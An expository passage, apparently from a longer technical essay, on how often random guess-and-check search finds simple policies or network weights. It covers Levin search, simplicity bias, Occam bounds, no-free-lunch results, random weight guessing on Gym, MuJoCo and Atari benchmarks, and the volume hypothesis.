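Guess-and-check could also run forever if it tries a program that never stops. Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, avoids this by limiting how long each program runs. In phase i, it runs every program of length l ≤ i for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps, so each additional bit halves the number of steps a program gets. A whole phase takes at most 2ⁱ steps because no program in the language is the beginning of another.

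If a program of l bits produces a solution and checks it in t steps, the search finds a solution within

4 × 2ˡ × t

steps, ignoring the cost of switching between programs. For a 12-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, the limit is about 16 million steps. The limit depends on l + log₂ t, so one extra bit of length costs as much as doubling the running time. A 12-bit program that takes a million steps is about as hard to find as a 22-bit program that takes a thousand.

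Levin's search is therefore at most a constant factor slower than the fastest program for the problem. But this factor is 2ˡ for a program of l bits, or about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 bits. The guarantee is useful in practice only when a very short program solves the problem.

In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), Jürgen Schmidhuber randomly guessed programs that compute a network's weights, instead of guessing the weights themselves. In one task, a network with 100 inputs had to count how many were on, and it had only three training examples. A very short program can solve this task by setting every weight to 1. Guessing the weights directly would require 800 correct bits if each weight took eight bits. The search found networks that also worked on new inputs, although three examples are far too few to determine 100 weights fitted separately.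 Schmidhuber described the paper's tasks as toy problems on which the search was feasible.

### From random programs to other maps

The coding theorem links Kolmogorov complexity to random guessing. Let P(x) be the probability that a universal computer prints x when coin flips determine its program. Then

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where c is a constant that does not depend on x. The left half is the counting argument again, since random bits spell out the shortest program with probability 2^(−K(x)). Levin proved the right half, which is harder. It rules out the possibility that an object without a short program is nevertheless likely because a great many long programs print it.

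We need only the left half to show that simple solutions turn up quickly. The right half gives the converse, that a particular object which turns up often must be simple.

Most policy languages are much weaker than a universal computer. A list of 30 rule slots, for example, cannot express every computation. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) asked how much of the theorem still holds for an ordinary map f from a finite set of inputs to outputs. In policy search, the input would be the code and the output the behaviour.

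Their argument starts with a list. Anyone who knows f and the size of the input set can run f on every input and count how often each output occurs. It is then possible to assign code words so that common outputs get short ones, with an output of probability P(x) getting about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. A likely output therefore has a short description, consisting of the map, the size of the input set and a code word. If the map itself is simple, the output must be simple too. Replacing K(x) with an estimate K̃(x) from a compression program gives the simplicity-bias bound,

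P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on x. To estimate a, Dingle and colleagues divide the logarithm of the number of outputs by the largest complexity among them.

The bound requires the map to be simple compared with its outputs and to be nonlinear. The map must also have many outputs, and far more inputs than outputs. It must not produce many outputs like the digits of π, which a compression program cannot compress even though a short program can print them.

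RNA folding is one example. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of building block that folds back and bonds to itself. The sequence of blocks is the input and the pattern of bonds is the output. For chains of 55 blocks, about 10³³ sequences fold into about 10¹³ patterns, an average of about 10²⁰ sequences per pattern. But less than 0.1% of the patterns account for more than half of the sequences. Dingle and colleagues folded 20,000 random sequences and estimated the probability and complexity of the resulting patterns. The bound fitted well with a = 0.32, which means that ten more bits of complexity lower a pattern's highest possible probability about ninefold.

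*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2018) applies the same framework to neural networks, with the weights as inputs and the function the network computes as the output. But the bias depends on the kind of network. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes settings in which networks become chaotic, and in the fully chaotic limit random weights produce every function with equal probability.

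### Why a simple output can still be rare

The bound for ordinary maps is only an upper bound. It limits how likely a complex output can be, but it does not guarantee that a simple output is likely. Dingle and colleagues found many outputs with probabilities far below the bound. For instance, a policy language might produce the simple behaviour "always go straight" only when all 30 slots hold the same particular rule, so a random search would almost never find it.

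*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that such exceptions come from unusually simple inputs, like 30 copies of one rule. Most inputs are complex, so the exceptions can have only a limited share of the total probability, and a typical random draw will be fairly close to the bound. But a search needs an output that solves the task, and the only simple solution could be among the exceptions.

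Simple outputs may also be outnumbered by complex ones, so a bias towards individual simple policies does not imply that most draws are simple. *A brief note on simplicity bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with binary strings. Among strings of 20 bits, one has no ones and 184,756 have exactly ten. Even if the string without ones is 10,000 times as likely as any particular string with ten, a draw with ten ones is still about 18 times as likely as the string without ones. The first Ms. Pac-Man policies, which averaged 15 rules, are another example.

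Some maps are strongly biased, but not towards simple outputs. Dingle and colleagues multiplied 32-bit strings by a matrix of random +1s and −1s and recorded only whether each number in the result was negative. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these likely outputs were no simpler than the rest. The matrix contains a lot of arbitrary information, and it determines which outputs are common. When they built the matrix from a single repeated row, a bias towards simple outputs appeared only if that row was simple.

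The action modules in Ms. Pac-Man are part of the map from rules to behaviour, so they affect which behaviours random policies tend to produce. A random policy is much more likely to chase edible ghosts than to trace a small square, even though the square is arguably simpler, because the designers included a module for chasing.

### Fewer trials and fewer examples

Simplicity can also make it safer to trust a solution that has passed a test. Suppose a learner looks for a rule that gives the right yes-or-no answer in every situation. Call a rule bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of situations. A bad rule passes N independent examples with a probability of less than (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). If the learner chooses from a set of |H| rules, the probability that any bad rule passes is at most |H| × e^(−εN). To keep it below δ, the learner needs

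N ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, provided that some rule in the set is correct. This is the Occam bound, which Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth published in 1987. For at most 10% errors with 95% confidence, 114 examples are enough for a set of 2¹² rules, and 238 are enough for 2³⁰.

The only property of the rules that the proof uses is their number, so short codes help because there are few of them. A learner choosing from any 4,096 complicated rules would need no more examples than one choosing from the 4,096 simplest, as long as the learner fixed the set before seeing the data.

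Guess-and-check has no fixed set of rules to choose from, but it behaves almost as if it had. Let p be the probability that one draw gives a completely correct rule. The search draws about 1/p rules before it finds one, and none of these draws depends on the data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, therefore describe it as choosing from an effective set of about 1/p rules. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that

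N > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for guess-and-check. The following figures again allow 10% errors with 95% confidence:

| Bits that must be right | Average trials to a correct rule | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 194 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 250 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 319 |
| 42 | 4.4 trillion | 402 |

The number of trials in the table is 1/p, while the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Going from 12 to 42 bits multiplies the number of trials by about a billion but only roughly doubles the number of examples. So a solution can be simple enough to generalise from a few hundred examples but far too complex to find by guessing.

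#### Random logic formulas

Berchenko (2024) worked out p for random logic formulas in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*. The task is to learn a function of n on/off variables from examples. Guess-and-check draws large random trees and returns the first one that agrees with all the examples. Each branching point in a tree is AND or OR with equal probability, and each leaf is a variable or its negation.

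A random tree is more likely to compute a simple function because many trees compute the same function, and simple functions have the most trees. Berchenko describes the functions as "uniformly-at-random constructed but not uniformly-at-random sampled". If the learner instead picked uniformly among all functions that fit the examples, its answers on new inputs would be no better than coin flips.

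The theorem uses an earlier result that a large random tree computes a given function of complexity L with a probability of at least ¼ × (1/8n)ᴸ. Guess-and-check therefore needs at most 4 × (8n)ᴸ trials on average. (Berchenko defines L as the number of ANDs and ORs in the smallest tree. A single variable would then have L = 0, and each of the 2n variables and negations would have a probability of at least ¼, which is impossible for n above 2. Counting leaves instead avoids the contradiction, and the figures below do so.)

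The function "(A and B) or C" has three leaves. With ten variables, the limit is about two million trials, and about 170 examples keep the risk below 5% that the rule found is less than 90% accurate. With 784 variables, one for each pixel of a small black-and-white image, the limit rises to about a trillion trials, but 290 examples are enough. Irrelevant variables increase the number of trials in this search, unlike the free bits in the simplest counting argument, because each leaf has to contain the right variable.

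Berchenko estimates, leaving out constant factors, that a million such images would be enough to learn a function with about 350,000 ANDs and ORs. For 90% accuracy, the same proof gives a function with about 12,000 leaves. The corresponding limit on the number of trials has more than 45,000 digits, so the example only describes what would happen if the search finished. Berchenko calls the algorithm computationally inefficient and its training a toy proof of concept.

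#### Random network weights

Buzaglo and colleagues applied the counting argument to neural networks. They assume that a narrow "teacher" network gives the correct answer in every case, and that guess-and-check draws the weights of a wider network with the same number of layers. Each weight is equally likely to take any of a limited number of values, including zero.

A network with ten inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output has 1,201 weights, including biases. In this example, each weight has four possible values, and a teacher network with three hidden neurons solves the task. The wide network copies the teacher if three of its hidden neurons have the teacher's 33 incoming weights and all 101 output-layer weights are right, including a zero for each of the 97 unused neurons. The other 1,067 weights lead into unused neurons and can take any value, so only 134 weights, or 268 bits, have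 to be right.

With p = 2⁻²⁶⁸, about 2,000 examples are enough, compared with about 17,000 from applying the Occam bound to all 1,201 weights. Random search would take about 5 × 10⁸⁰ trials on average. The true p is somewhat higher, since any three neurons can reproduce the teacher, but it is still far too low for the search to be feasible. The result still explains how a large network with random weights could generalise after fitting its data.

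Both theorems assume independent examples, error-free labels and independent draws from a distribution fixed in advance. Buzaglo and colleagues can allow an imperfect teacher, but the number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For continuous weights, they require the examples to lie at least a minimum distance from the teacher's decision boundaries.

They also hold only if the narrow teacher exists, which is hard to check. For the image classifier ResNet50, the bound from Buzaglo and colleagues would match an error rate of 25% on the ImageNet photo collection if a teacher with 5% of the network's width and about 159,000 weights could do the task perfectly. They note that standard training may fail to find such a teacher even if one exists.

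The theorems do not directly apply to Ms. Pac-Man, where a policy gets an average score over three games instead of passing or failing many independent tests. The game also does not provide a correct label for each decision.

### Where the argument stops

Without redundancy, simple solutions have no advantage. Suppose every string of one to 30 bits is a different policy and all are equally likely. There are about 2.1 billion such strings, so a given 12-bit policy comes up on average once in 2.1 billion draws instead of once in 4,096. Buzaglo and colleagues make the same point with their end marker. If the search draws only complete descriptions, with nothing after the marker, short descriptions lose the free bits that made them common. A search's designers can restore the advantage by drawing short descriptions more often, but the bias then comes from their choice of distribution.

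The unknown constants can be larger than the differences in complexity between policies. If translating between two languages takes up to 100 bits, a 12-bit policy in one may need 112 bits in the other, which raises the expected number of trials by a factor of about 10³⁰. According to *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), the only rigorously proven version of the simplicity-bias bound uses true Kolmogorov complexity and holds for sufficiently complex functions. Dingle and colleagues also found that the bias was much less clear in RNA chains about ten nucleotides long. The theory is therefore least reliable for very short codes, which are the only ones a blind search can find.

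The theory does not cover adaptive searches such as CEM, which draws only its first round of trials from the starting distribution. After that round, 2ᵏ can greatly overestimate or underestimate the number of trials CEM needs. CEM needs far fewer when parts of the solution already earn points, as with the hidden ten-bit string, and more when the rules help only as a complete set, which can be the case even for a short solution.

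The guarantee for new situations does not apply to CEM either, because it requires candidates drawn without looking at the data, and CEM uses the scores from each round to choose the next candidates. One could still test the final policy on fresh examples, but that test would not require the number of bits in the policy's code.

### Accessibility instead of simplicity

All of these results depend on p, and simplicity matters only by raising p. A complicated rule is just as quick to find, and needs just as few examples, if the starting distribution gives it the same probability as a simple one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) warns against calling some mathematical property "simplicity" and then treating a preference for it as an application of Occam's razor, and it describes the choice of language as part of the bias.

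In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out that any starting distribution can count as a preference for simplicity, because one can always invent a language that gives the distribution's most likely objects the shortest codes. They propose replacing simplicity with accessibility, which depends on the information a learner already has, called its vantage point.

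An object is accessible if a short pointer leads to it. To pass on the text of *Hamlet*, one can send the whole play, a compressed file or a download command. The title alone is enough if the recipient knows where to find a copy. The play is equally complex in each case, but the pointer can be shorter when the recipient has access to more tools and information.

In the formal version, programs run on a universal computer with access to a store of background information. A Solomonoff inductor is a predictor that averages over all these programs, weighting each by 2⁻ˡ, where l is the program's length in bits. Its total loss, in bits, exceeds that of any one program by at most about that program's length. If a 12-bit command can fetch a good predictor from the store, the inductor's loss over the whole sequence is at most about 12 bits more than that predictor's, even if the predictor is gigabytes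 long.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a tighter limit. Up to a constant, a rival's advantage is at most the amount of information about the data that its code contains and the vantage point lacks. A program containing next year's football results would have a large advantage, but nobody can write it today. Padding a program with random bits can make it very long but gives it no advantage, because the bits contain no information about the data.

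This is consistent with how action modules helped in Ms. Pac-Man and how program fragments helped in InnateCoder. Both gave the search more information at the start, which made solutions easier to find without making the behaviour itself simpler.

However, the theory covers prediction, not choosing actions, and it assumes the inductor has unlimited computing time. A policy may have a short pointer and still take far too long to compute. Levin's search takes this time into account, whereas Ebtekar and colleagues leave time-limited accessibility to future work.

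The argument can also become circular. If "accessible" just means "likely under the starting distribution", then random search finds accessible solutions quickly by definition. The claim is informative only if one can estimate accessibility before the search. A designer could, for instance, count the modules and rules that a known good policy needs, predict p from this count, and compare the prediction with the share of random policies that reach the same score.

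## How often do control tasks have simple solutions?

Nobody has counted how many control tasks have simple solutions, and the count would depend on the choice of tasks and policy language. On a few well-known benchmarks, random guessing finds a good policy within a few dozen tries. On others, good policies have a simple form, such as a weighted sum of the observations, but still contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. These benchmarks are not a fair sample of control tasks, because researchers tend to adopt tasks they expect to be solvable.

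### No free lunch

A bias towards simple policies cannot help on every task. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. In their setting, a problem f gives one of finitely many scores to each of finitely many candidates. A method a tries m different candidates and sees a sequence of scores d. The theorem states that the sum over all problems,

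Σ P(d | f, m, a),

is the same for every method a.

Suppose there are only three policies, and each either works or fails, which makes eight possible problems. A search that tries two different policies finds a working one in six of the eight, even if it uses the first result to choose the second policy. This is because, across all eight problems, one policy's score carries no information about the scores of the others.

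The equality disappears when some problems are more likely than others. Suppose exactly one of the three policies works. If each is equally likely to work, every order of trying them takes two trials on average. If the shortest policy has an 80% chance of working and the other two have 10% each, trying the shortest first takes 1.3 trials on average, and trying it last takes 2.7. In Wolpert and Macready's geometric description, a method's average performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems.

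They add that the problems must have the particular structure that the method exploits, not just some structure. A search for short policies gains nothing on tasks whose regularities favour long ones. Szita and Lőrincz therefore needed evidence both that good policies tend to be short and that their search is biased towards short ones.

### Is the world compressible?

For this they cited Schmidhuber's *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), which treats the history of a universe as a string of symbols printed by a program. With three symbols, there are 3ⁿ strings of length n but fewer than 3ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 symbols, so fewer than one history in 59,000 can be shortened by more than ten symbols. Our history appears to be one of the exceptions, because electrons all behave alike and the same physical laws keep holding. Schmidhuber argues that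 learning is possible only in such regular universes, since elsewhere the past contains no usable information about the future.

This argument is about the world's history, and a regular world can still contain tasks that have no short, practical policy. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, and so does a program that plays perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but no computer could finish that search. Szita and Lőrincz needed policies that were short in their own rule language and could choose a move every 0.2 seconds.

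In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured how much trained neural networks can compress the labels of real datasets. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images in ten classes. Writing down every label takes about 166,000 bits. If a classifier gives every correct label a probability of 90%, a code based on its predictions needs only about 7,600 bits, plus the bits that describe the classifier. Random labels would almost never compress this much, because the probability of saving k bits is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ.

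Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of two image collections and most of the tabular datasets they tried. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, also did provably better than chance on tables with no spatial structure. Regularities therefore seem common and partly shared between fields.

But a dataset can be far from random and still need a long description. If the classifier in the example takes 60,000 bits, the total is well under half the original size, yet nobody could guess those 60,000 bits. The study also looked at supervised learning, where the data contain the right answers, and did not measure the length of policies for control tasks.

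A more ordinary explanation for why tasks look simple is that people made them simple. They choose the observations, rewards and benchmarks, and usually drop tasks on which nothing works. In 2006 Szita and Lőrincz argued that games reduce this danger because their rules are fixed in advance, whereas a researcher can adjust a maze task to suit an algorithm. However, Szita and Lőrincz still chose the observations, the modules and the single game level.

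### Guessing the weights of a network

Guessing a neural network's weights at random can test whether a benchmark has easily found solutions. In the 1990s, researchers proposed elaborate methods for training recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996) reported that random guessing solved several of the problems used to test these methods faster than the methods themselves did. In *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999) counted the guesses needed. They drew each weight between −100 and 100 until a network correctly classified 100 sequences of 500 to 600 steps.

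| Task | Random guesses, on average | Trials reported for an earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Remember one bit | 6 | 1,600 |
| Odd or even number of ones | 2,906 | 3,400, with 12% errors |
| The same, with noisy inputs | 41,400 | 3,400, with 12% errors |
| Recognise and remember three real numbers | 68,000 | 2,900 |

The first task has three free parameters, and getting their signs right is almost enough to solve it. There are only eight combinations of signs, so about three bits matter. Noise and real-valued patterns require more precise weights, which makes guessing much slower. The architecture also mattered, since removing the hidden units' connections to themselves from a larger network cut the average on the noise-free odd-or-even task from 2,797 guesses to 250.

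These are classification tasks, but Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, applied the same idea to five classic control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test environments. For each of three network sizes, they drew 10,000 sets of weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and tested each set in 20 episodes. The smallest network had no hidden layer, so its output depended on a weighted sum of the observations.

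| Task | Solved at | Best with no hidden layer | Best with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 195 | 200 | 200 |
| Mountain Car, continuous force | 90 | 0 | 96.1 |
| Mountain Car, three actions | −110 | −120.2 | −123.3 |
| Acrobot: swing up a two-part arm | −60 | −75.6 | −76.0 |
| Pendulum: swing up and balance | −140 | −811.6 | −635.3 |

In CartPole, over 3% of the smallest networks solved the task, so guess-and-check would need about 33 draws. Oller and colleagues call the task trivial. In Continuous Mountain Car, between one and ten of the 10,000 larger networks succeeded. In Pendulum, even the best network was far from the required score. The thresholds come from leaderboards, so a policy can miss one and still be useful. An Acrobot score of −76, for instance, means the arm reached its target height after about 76 steps.

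The CartPole result is due to the ease of the task, not to the search method. The Mountain Car result also depends on the representation. When Oller and colleagues gave each neuron an extra constant input, the larger networks' best score fell from 96.1 to 74.2, below the threshold.

### Linear policies for simulated bodies

Harder benchmarks use the physics simulator MuJoCo to test whether a learner can make simulated bodies walk, hop or swim. In 2017 Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues trained linear policies for these tasks with natural policy gradients, a method that learns from the rewards of individual actions. A linear policy computes each joint's force as a weighted sum of the observations.

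Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) replaced this method with a simpler relative of evolution strategies in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their method starts with every weight at zero, draws random directions and tries a small step forwards and backwards along each. It then moves the weights towards the better side, in proportion to the difference in score. The full version also rescales the observations, divides each update by the spread of the scores and can ignore directions in which both steps did badly.

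The table shows the average number of episodes before a policy reached a set score. TRPO, a standard method at the time, trained neural networks. The number of weights is the number of observations times the number of forces.

| Task | Weights in a linear policy | Random search, best version | Natural gradient, linear | TRPO, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 16 | 100 | 1,450 | not reached |
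| Hopper | 33 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 102 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 102 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 888 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,392 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

So reaching these scores doesn't require a neural network. But a linear policy can still take many bits to describe. At eight bits per weight, the Humanoid policy takes about 51,000. Even for HalfCheetah, if only the signs of the 102 weights mattered, blind guessing would take about 5 × 10³⁰ draws to find the right ones. The search succeeded because slightly better weights earn slightly higher scores, so it could improve the weights gradually. Oller and colleagues object to calling such methods "random search" because the methods learn from earlier trials.

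The comparison also favours random search somewhat. Mania and colleagues chose its settings separately for each task, using the same three random seeds they used to report results. With 100 new seeds, it succeeded in about 70% of runs on most tasks but in only 20% on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, it averaged 5,024 points after ten million time steps, while a neural-network method called SAC reached about 11,500. Nobody knows the best score a linear policy could achieve there, so the gap could come from the linear format or from the search.

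The cross-entropy method (CEM) did worse than random search on four of these tasks, in results that Mania and colleagues took from another paper. After a million time steps, CEM scored about 500 on Hopper and about −400 on HalfCheetah, while random search scored 3,047 and 2,345. If CEM was searching through neural networks, as the other methods in that comparison did, the policy format may explain much of the difference. Either way, a task can have a good linear policy without CEM quickly finding a good policy.

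Scores can make a simple policy look more capable than it is. In the Humanoid task, a policy earns five points for every time step without a fall, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000. Earlier papers had counted scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as success. Mania and colleagues raised the threshold to 6,000 and removed the five-point bonus during training, because the bonus led their search to policies that stood still. Some of their successful policies hopped on one leg or walked backwards. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that these benchmarks are more about exploiting the simulator's approximations than about learning a reasonable way to walk.

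### Atari games

In 2017 Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues used only mutation and selection to evolve networks with more than four million weights to play Atari games. On a few games, even randomly guessed weights beat some established learning methods, although Atari games seem less suited to simple policies because the agent sees the whole screen.

They stored each network as a list of random seeds, one for the starting weights and one for each mutation. With 32-bit seeds, a network that has gone through 100 mutations takes about 3,200 bits to store, compared with more than 100 million for its weights. This description is short only if the random-number generator is already available, and the network's behaviour may still be hard to summarise. But with the generator, any network found within a million random draws can be described in about 20 bits by the number of its draw.

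In 2018 Dennis Wilson and colleagues evolved small programs out of image-processing and arithmetic functions, and many were competitive with neural networks. One of their Centipede players only moved down and to the left while firing. This policy shows that a fixed action can do surprisingly well in Centipede, but it provides little evidence that the search could find compact solutions to games in which the player has to react.

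### Simple policies with complicated value functions

A task can have a simple policy even when its value function, which predicts future reward, is complicated. For example, an agent might have to reach the exit at the right-hand end of a corridor of 1,000 cells. Each cell has a fixed penalty of one to eight points, with no pattern from cell to cell, and the game ends only at the exit. The best policy is "go right". The value of a cell is minus the sum of the penalties still to come, so a table of values has to contain the penalties, which take 3,000 bits. A policy search can ignore them because they don't affect which way to go.

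Ms. Pac-Man has a similar asymmetry. The rule "flee when a ghost is less than three steps away" works whether ten or 100 dots are left, but the expected future score depends on how many remain. A method that learns values has to account for that difference, unless it learns only which action is best.

In some control problems, the forms of the best policy and its value function are known. In the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is a quadratic function of both. The best policy is linear and its value function is quadratic. With as many observations and forces as Humanoid has, the policy would have 6,392 coefficients and the value function 70,876. Mania and colleagues found nearly optimal policies for a difficult example of this problem, though methods that first learned a model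 of the system needed less data.

A policy that rates outcomes can also be more compact than one that specifies actions directly. Szita and Lőrincz's Tetris controller uses only a few weights to rate the board each possible placement would produce, whereas a list of where to put each piece on every possible board would be enormous. Whether a task has a compact solution therefore depends partly on whether the policy language can express ratings and one-step lookahead.

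### Tasks that resist short policies

A task requires a long policy if success depends on many arbitrary facts. Suppose a door opens only after the right sequence of 30 moves, with four options at each step and no clues. The sequence contains 60 bits. If it follows no pattern, no policy that opens the door can be much shorter than 60 bits, unless the agent can look the sequence up. A delivery driver's policy likewise has to contain a street map or a rule for consulting one.

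Most conceivable tasks have no simple solution. With 20 states and four actions, listing a policy's action in every state takes 40 bits, and fewer than 2³⁰ policies can have descriptions shorter than 30 bits. If each task has one correct policy and all policies are equally likely to be correct, fewer than one task in 1,000 has a solution that short. Tasks that people care about are presumably much more regular, but many also depend on specific facts about places, people or equipment.

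A long policy isn't always hard to learn. The delivery driver can learn one street at a time, because each correct turn saves some time. In the locked-door task, only the complete sequence earns a reward, so guess-and-check would need about 10¹⁸ tries on average, and CEM would do no better.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search doesn't show that a task has no simple solution. If 10,000 independent draws all fail, we can be 95% confident that the solution density is below 0.03%. But a task with a single 30-bit solution has a density of about one in a billion, so we would expect 10,000 draws to miss it.

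The search may also have drawn weights from the wrong distribution. In continuous Mountain Car, the car is too weak to drive straight up the hill and must rock back and forth. A good strategy is to push in whichever direction the car is already moving. A network without a hidden layer can do this with only two weights, for example zero for position and 100 for velocity. But the velocity never exceeds 0.07, so a weight of 1 produces at most 7% of the available force, and Oller and colleagues' distribution almost never produces a weight near 100. None of their 10,000 networks of the smallest size solved the task. Larger networks multiply weights from several layers, which probably explains why some of them pushed hard enough.

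Similarly, Mania and colleagues could not train a linear policy for Humanoid on the raw observations, but their search succeeded after they rescaled each observation using its mean and standard deviation. A linear policy for the rescaled observations is also a linear policy for the raw ones, apart from a constant offset. The rescaling therefore changed which policies the search was likely to try while hardly changing which were possible.

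*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) trained linear policies to imitate demonstrations. These policies were competitive on several MuJoCo tasks, but not on Ant and Humanoid within reasonable training time. The 2018 results showed that linear policies can handle both bodies. The 2020 study used newer versions of the tasks and a different training signal, so its failure may have had several causes.

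Sometimes a task has a simple solution that is long when written in the policy language. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio describe a task in which a network has to remember one particular event among many. That instruction fits in a sentence, but the network needs a separate input for each kind of event, so it has too many weights to guess. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had earlier used LSTM, a network they designed, to solve a hard memory problem that random search could not solve quickly. LSTM's built-in memory cells made a suitable solution much easier to learn.

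Goldblum and colleagues note that no general method can prove that an object lacks a short description, so researchers usually cannot prove that a task has no simple policy in any language. They can, however, test all the short policies within one fixed language. In Ms. Pac-Man, 42 rules with three priorities give about two million ordered lists of up to three rules. Playing three games with each list would take about six million games, or 40 times as many as one of the 2007 training runs. This test could show whether any three-rule policy comes close to the six-rule one, although the best candidates would need many more games to separate skill from luck.

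## What happens when a neural network's weights are guessed at random?

Guessing all of a neural network's weights works only on very small problems. Networks that fit their training data by luck generalise to new data, but usually less well than networks trained by gradient descent. Guessing works far better when it starts from the weights of a large language model already trained on text. A few thousand random changes to such a model often include some that clearly raise its scores on arithmetic and other tasks.

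### The volume hypothesis

A modern neural network usually has many more weights than it needs to fit its training examples, so countless settings of the weights fit those examples perfectly. Some of them do badly on new examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error on a small batch of examples. It tends to end at settings that do well on new examples, and the usual explanation is that SGD itself is biased towards them. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed another explanation, the volume hypothesis. It holds that settings that do well on new examples make up most of the volume of settings that fit the training data, so almost any method that finds a fit will find a good one.

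Guess-and-check can test this hypothesis because its only bias among fitting weights comes from the distribution it samples. If the hypothesis is right, random weights that fit should generalise about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein tested this in 2024 and found that the random weights did worse. They also argued that the contrary results of Chiang and colleagues came from how that study handled initialisation and loss normalisation.

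The tasks had two classes and at most 32 training examples, because guessing soon takes too much computation. If a random network chose each label uniformly at random, about one network in 4.3 billion would label all 32 examples correctly. With ten classes, it would be one in 10³².

Instead of guessing weights, Yang and colleagues (2026) used techniques from molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of particles. They used larger training sets and estimated how much of the weight space produces each combination of training and test performance. In many of their models, the most common test performance among weights that fit the training data matched or beat that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

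### Counting networks instead of guessing them

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the two results differ because of the amount of training data, so they studied training sets of intermediate size. They used networks whose weights are each +1 or −1, and two collections of small images in ten classes, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, which can be set in 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ ways. They wanted to know what fraction of the networks that get every training example right have each possible test accuracy.

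The Wang–Landau algorithm, from statistical physics, estimates such counts without listing the networks. It walks at random from network to network, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps an estimated count for every combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts a move from a combination with estimated count g to one with estimated count g′ with probability

min(1, g/g′).

If one combination is estimated to contain 1,000 times as many networks as another, the walk accepts only one in 1,000 proposed moves from the smaller to the larger, but always accepts the reverse. When the estimates are correct, this exactly offsets the larger combination's greater number of networks, so the walk visits all combinations equally often. The algorithm starts with equal estimates and multiplies the current combination's estimate by a fixed factor after every step. Once the visits are roughly even,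 it replaces the factor with its square root and continues. The longest run took 645 hours.

The table shows the results for the smallest network on MNIST, except for the last column, which covers all three network designs and both image collections. The typical fitting network has the test accuracy with the highest count. Counts fall steeply on both sides of that accuracy, so a random fitting network would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to it.

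| Training examples | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Gaps in all six cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 21.2–30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 8.3–16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 5.4–13.5 |

The typical randomly guessed network that fits just 30 examples scores well above the 10% that random answers would achieve. The network's design therefore favours useful functions even when the training method does not. However, gradient descent reached higher accuracy with 300 examples than the typical guessed network did with 600.

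Pakman and colleagues compared the typical networks with two versions of gradient descent, one using all examples at each step and one using small batches. The gap shrank in all 12 comparisons between 30 and 300 examples, but widened again in four of them between 300 and 600, by amounts within the variation between training runs.

How much the gap narrowed also depends on the measure. The relative gap widened on MNIST, where the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

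The results fit the suggestion that random weights catch up as the data grow, but 600 examples are too few to show that they catch up completely, as many of Yang and colleagues' models did. Pakman and colleagues also point out that networks with two-valued weights differ from the usual kind, whose weights vary continuously.

### Why more data helps random networks

A simple calculation shows how data can make up for the lack of training. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights compute the function f. Guess-and-check rejects every function that disagrees with the data and leaves the odds between the remaining ones unchanged. It therefore returns a fitting function f with probability

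P(f) / (sum of P over all fitting functions).

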